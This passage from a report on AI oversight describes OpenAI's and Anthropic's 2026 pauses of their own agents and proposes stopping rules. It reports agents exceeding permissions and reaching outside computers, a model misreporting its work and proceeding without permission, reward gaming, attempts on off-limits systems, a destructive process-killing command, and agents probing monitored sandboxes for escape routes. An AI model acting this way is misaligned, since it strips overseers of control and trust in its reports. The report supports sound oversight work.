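The two tasks were also unusually well suited to this approach. OpenAI's team started with no old code, and Bun's had an old program to copy. Many companies have something in between, such as a ten-year-old system with patchy tests and undocumented rules that customers depend on. Lopopolo warns against assuming that his team's results will generalise without a similar investment in structure and tools. An essay on the software site martinfowler.com, also called *Harness Engineering*, adds that such tools "can only go so far" in replacing developers' experience and should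 direct people's attention to where it matters most.

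## OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses of their own agents

The engineers behind both of those projects work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2026 each company also paused some of its own agents. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which models went beyond what their developers had permitted during tests, training or internal use. In some cases, the models reached other organisations' computers.

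Much of the work OpenAI and Anthropic stopped was reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. An RL environment is a task plus the software that scores it. The model already works as an agent at this stage, running commands and using tools, so its developer is accountable for a delegated system long before any customer is.

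| Company and date in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | What preceded the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | Employees' use of a long-running model | Use of other models | Replays of past failures, and new monitoring |
| OpenAI, July to August | Two weeks of RL on models meant for release, and the largest planned run until 28 August | Smaller runs and tests | New safety and security requirements |
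| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Attacks by its own agents, then repairs |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Plans to train new models from the same base | No restart for this version |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to RL environments, for about a month | Testing and repair of those environments | New certification of each repaired environment |
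| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Lower-risk RL | New monitoring, and rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic, from November | Start of training for its next model | Availability of current models | A new start date in January |

### Full stops and reduced authority

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave it to some employees, saw behaviour that its tests had missed, and withdrew it. OpenAI later returned the model to limited use with less authority and a monitor that follows the whole session, because actions that are acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session, and the user then decides whether to continue. The user is the weak point, because they want the task finished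 and may get used to clicking "continue".

The August response was more selective. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume, giving priority to safety research. On 18 August, many workloads were still paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

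OpenAI's September pause came closest to a full stop. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that RL training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September for the incident, which doesn't fit that timeline. The models no longer had internet access when training resumed, and in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presented training without internet access as the company's general approach to frontier models. The pause therefore led to a lasting reduction in the models' authority.

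In the separate case of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI withheld a release rather than interrupting work in progress. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was not always honest about what it had done and continued with tasks without asking permission, and that it was worse than its predecessor in both respects. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

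Anthropic mostly limited which tasks its agents could do. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most RL had resumed, but some environments were awaiting human review and others were awaiting better monitoring software.

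### Anthropic's overloaded reviewers and reassigned engineers

Anthropic's freeze in April began because the company was producing RL environments faster than it could review them. Software flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and flawed environments arrived faster than staff could fix or remove them. Anthropic stopped all changes to the environments it trained on, rebuilt the review process and required a new certificate for every repaired environment. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use.

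Pausing the flow of new environments gave Anthropic time to improve verification, which would have been hard while they kept arriving. But the pause didn't change how reviewers handled flags. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing flags.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers switched to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic dates the effort to early April, before the incidents it disclosed in July, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as new in August. The effort therefore can't count as a response to those incidents. It didn't prevent them either, because it hardened Anthropic's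 own systems and, as the company concedes, overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. That is better than lending people for a fixed period, since a team can't leave with the work half done. But Anthropic hasn't published the criteria.

On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that more than 100 further employees would move to safety projects. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that they came from the teams that make the models more capable. Moving them should add capacity for checking and also slow the growth of what needs checking, whereas moving product engineers in April could mainly add capacity.

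### Who decided

Both companies' statements mostly use "we". Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but that doesn't establish that Jain made it. Anthropic credits its security team with directing the April effort, which took precedence over research where necessary.

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report republished by DT Next, cites employees who said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Months before the July incident, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its new models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to keep the release on schedule. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes security reports seriously.

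If that account is right, the people at OpenAI who saw a reason to stop the tests were not the people who had the power to stop them. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight require one person to have both the reason and the power.

### What a stopping rule needs

A stopping rule has four parts: a trigger, someone with the authority to act on it, a safe state for unfinished work, and conditions for a restart. For the insurer's claims agent, the trigger might be four wrong decisions in a sample of 50. The duty manager could then suspend the agent without calling the head of claims. Unfinished drafts would go back to the handlers, and no payments would go out. The agent would return after a new sample met a standard the insurer had set beforehand.

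OpenAI's clearest published trigger applies to single alerts. If its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Neither company published a threshold for the longer pauses. They seem to have decided case by case, much as the Michigan hospital did when it paused its sepsis alerts.

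On 28 September OpenAI made a more complete proposal. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument about the risks, based on evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Developers would then need a reason to continue a run, instead of continuing by default until someone found a reason to stop.

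According to a Chinese-language account by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines also require someone outside the training team to write a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable owners in this report's sense, because they answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. A dissenting report might also have obliged someone to give the two employees' warning a written answer.

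Under the same guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This makes overload safer, because runs stop when there are too many alerts for the staff on call to handle. At the company that doubled its output, more code went through unread instead. But acknowledging an alert may take only a click, so busy staff could keep a run going without investigating the alert.

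The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of finished models. In November, OpenAI described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It said its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves it unclear when the group must do so.

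Training has an unusually good safe state because developers save copies of a model as they go. In February, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. Pausing alone would have kept what the model had learned in those three days.

Restoring an earlier copy doesn't undo what an agent has already done elsewhere, just as suspending Waymo's service didn't clear its cars from the streets. Anthropic's new evaluation monitor therefore blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as data it generated or work it graded, so that they can remove its influence.

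### Restarts based on evidence, repairs or time

A company can restart its agents after a set time, after completing repairs, or after seeing evidence that the agents now behave differently. Amazon's reported 90-day reset would have been based on time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's restarts mostly followed a mixture of repairs and evidence.

Before OpenAI restored the long-running model, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The replay provided some direct evidence, which is better than waiting, but OpenAI gave no counts and had built the safeguards with those same failures in mind. One of the misses was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end if it had not timed out, so its low severity seems to have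 depended on luck.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest RL run restarted on 28 August, after repairs were complete and new safety and security requirements were in place. The post also reports an encouraging test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went after off-limits systems in 56 per cent of attempts and Astra in none, but OpenAI didn't present this result as a condition of the restart. OpenAI had to stop again 23 days later. The second incident shows that the August conditions weren't enough for the company as a whole, though not that they were wrong for the RL run, since it may have involved a different kind of work.

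Before the October restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired. OpenAI also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a fairly modest claim. The news reports don't say whether the agents failed when they tried again after the repairs. Such a failure would be the best reason to restart.

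If agents had overstepped in 1 run in 1,000 before a repair, an owner would need about 3,000 clean runs afterwards to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen. At 300 runs a day, that takes ten days. A fixed waiting period can therefore make sense if somebody uses it to test the agents, but leaving them switched off for ten days provides no evidence that the repair worked.

Of these pauses, Anthropic's delay of its next model is the closest to a restart on a set date. Amodei moved pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei had raised the standards the company must meet first, so the restart presumably depends on a test as well. But Anthropic has publicly committed only to a delay of at least six weeks, and outsiders couldn't tell in January whether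 it had met the standards or had decided not to wait any longer.

### The cost of stopping

Neither company was acting under a rule like the one that makes US federal agencies discontinue non-compliant AI, and both had commercial reasons to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that OpenAI's August announcement came days after Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a training pause. That pause had lasted several weeks and was mostly over, so it probably began before or soon after Anthropic gave those assurances.

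The argument against pausing alone is that less careful rivals will get ahead. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but weakened that commitment in February. Later in the year, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Brockman wrote that their pause put the company at a competitive disadvantage, and that they chose it without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They want shared standards so that the more cautious company doesn't lose out. Amodei called six weeks substantial when the leading US companies are often only a few months apart; it would be half of a three-month lead.

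This argument has some force for long pauses, but it's a poor reason not to have a stopping rule. If an owner will never stop while a rival keeps going, the option to stop is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Refusing to stop early can also cost more later. OpenAI's two main training pauses totalled 25 days, and it now estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Delaying the spring tests to add monitoring might well have been cheaper.

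Partial stops also reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing. OpenAI could clear one workload at a time and Anthropic one environment at a time, so neither had to choose between stopping everything and stopping nothing. An owner who can isolate the faulty part will probably stop sooner. But pauses of a few weeks don't show that either company would stay paused for six months while a rival released better models.

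For most owners, the main drawback of a pause is the backlog. Suppose the insurer's agent drafts decisions on 400 small claims a day, and the handlers could deal with 150 a day without it. Pausing the agent for 11 working days would leave 2,750 claims waiting. If the insurer has also let its handlers forget how to do the work unaided, the head of claims will be under pressure to restart the agent regardless of the evidence.

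### What outsiders could check

The companies are almost the only source for these pauses' dates, scope and reasons. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that neither organisation had verified the patches, and training had by then been running for three weeks.

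A stopping rule also depends on someone noticing the trigger. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the company's earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. So when a laboratory reports no pause, outsiders can't tell whether it had no incidents or failed to detect them.

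Access improved somewhat on 16 November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training records and monitoring systems. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi argues that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

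Apollo will examine whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it. Apollo could also test the stopping rule with fairly little effort. OpenAI's guidelines call for records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. If OpenAI kept its alert records in the same way, an assessor could pick 50 high-priority alerts at random and check whether the run stopped each time an alert went unanswered.
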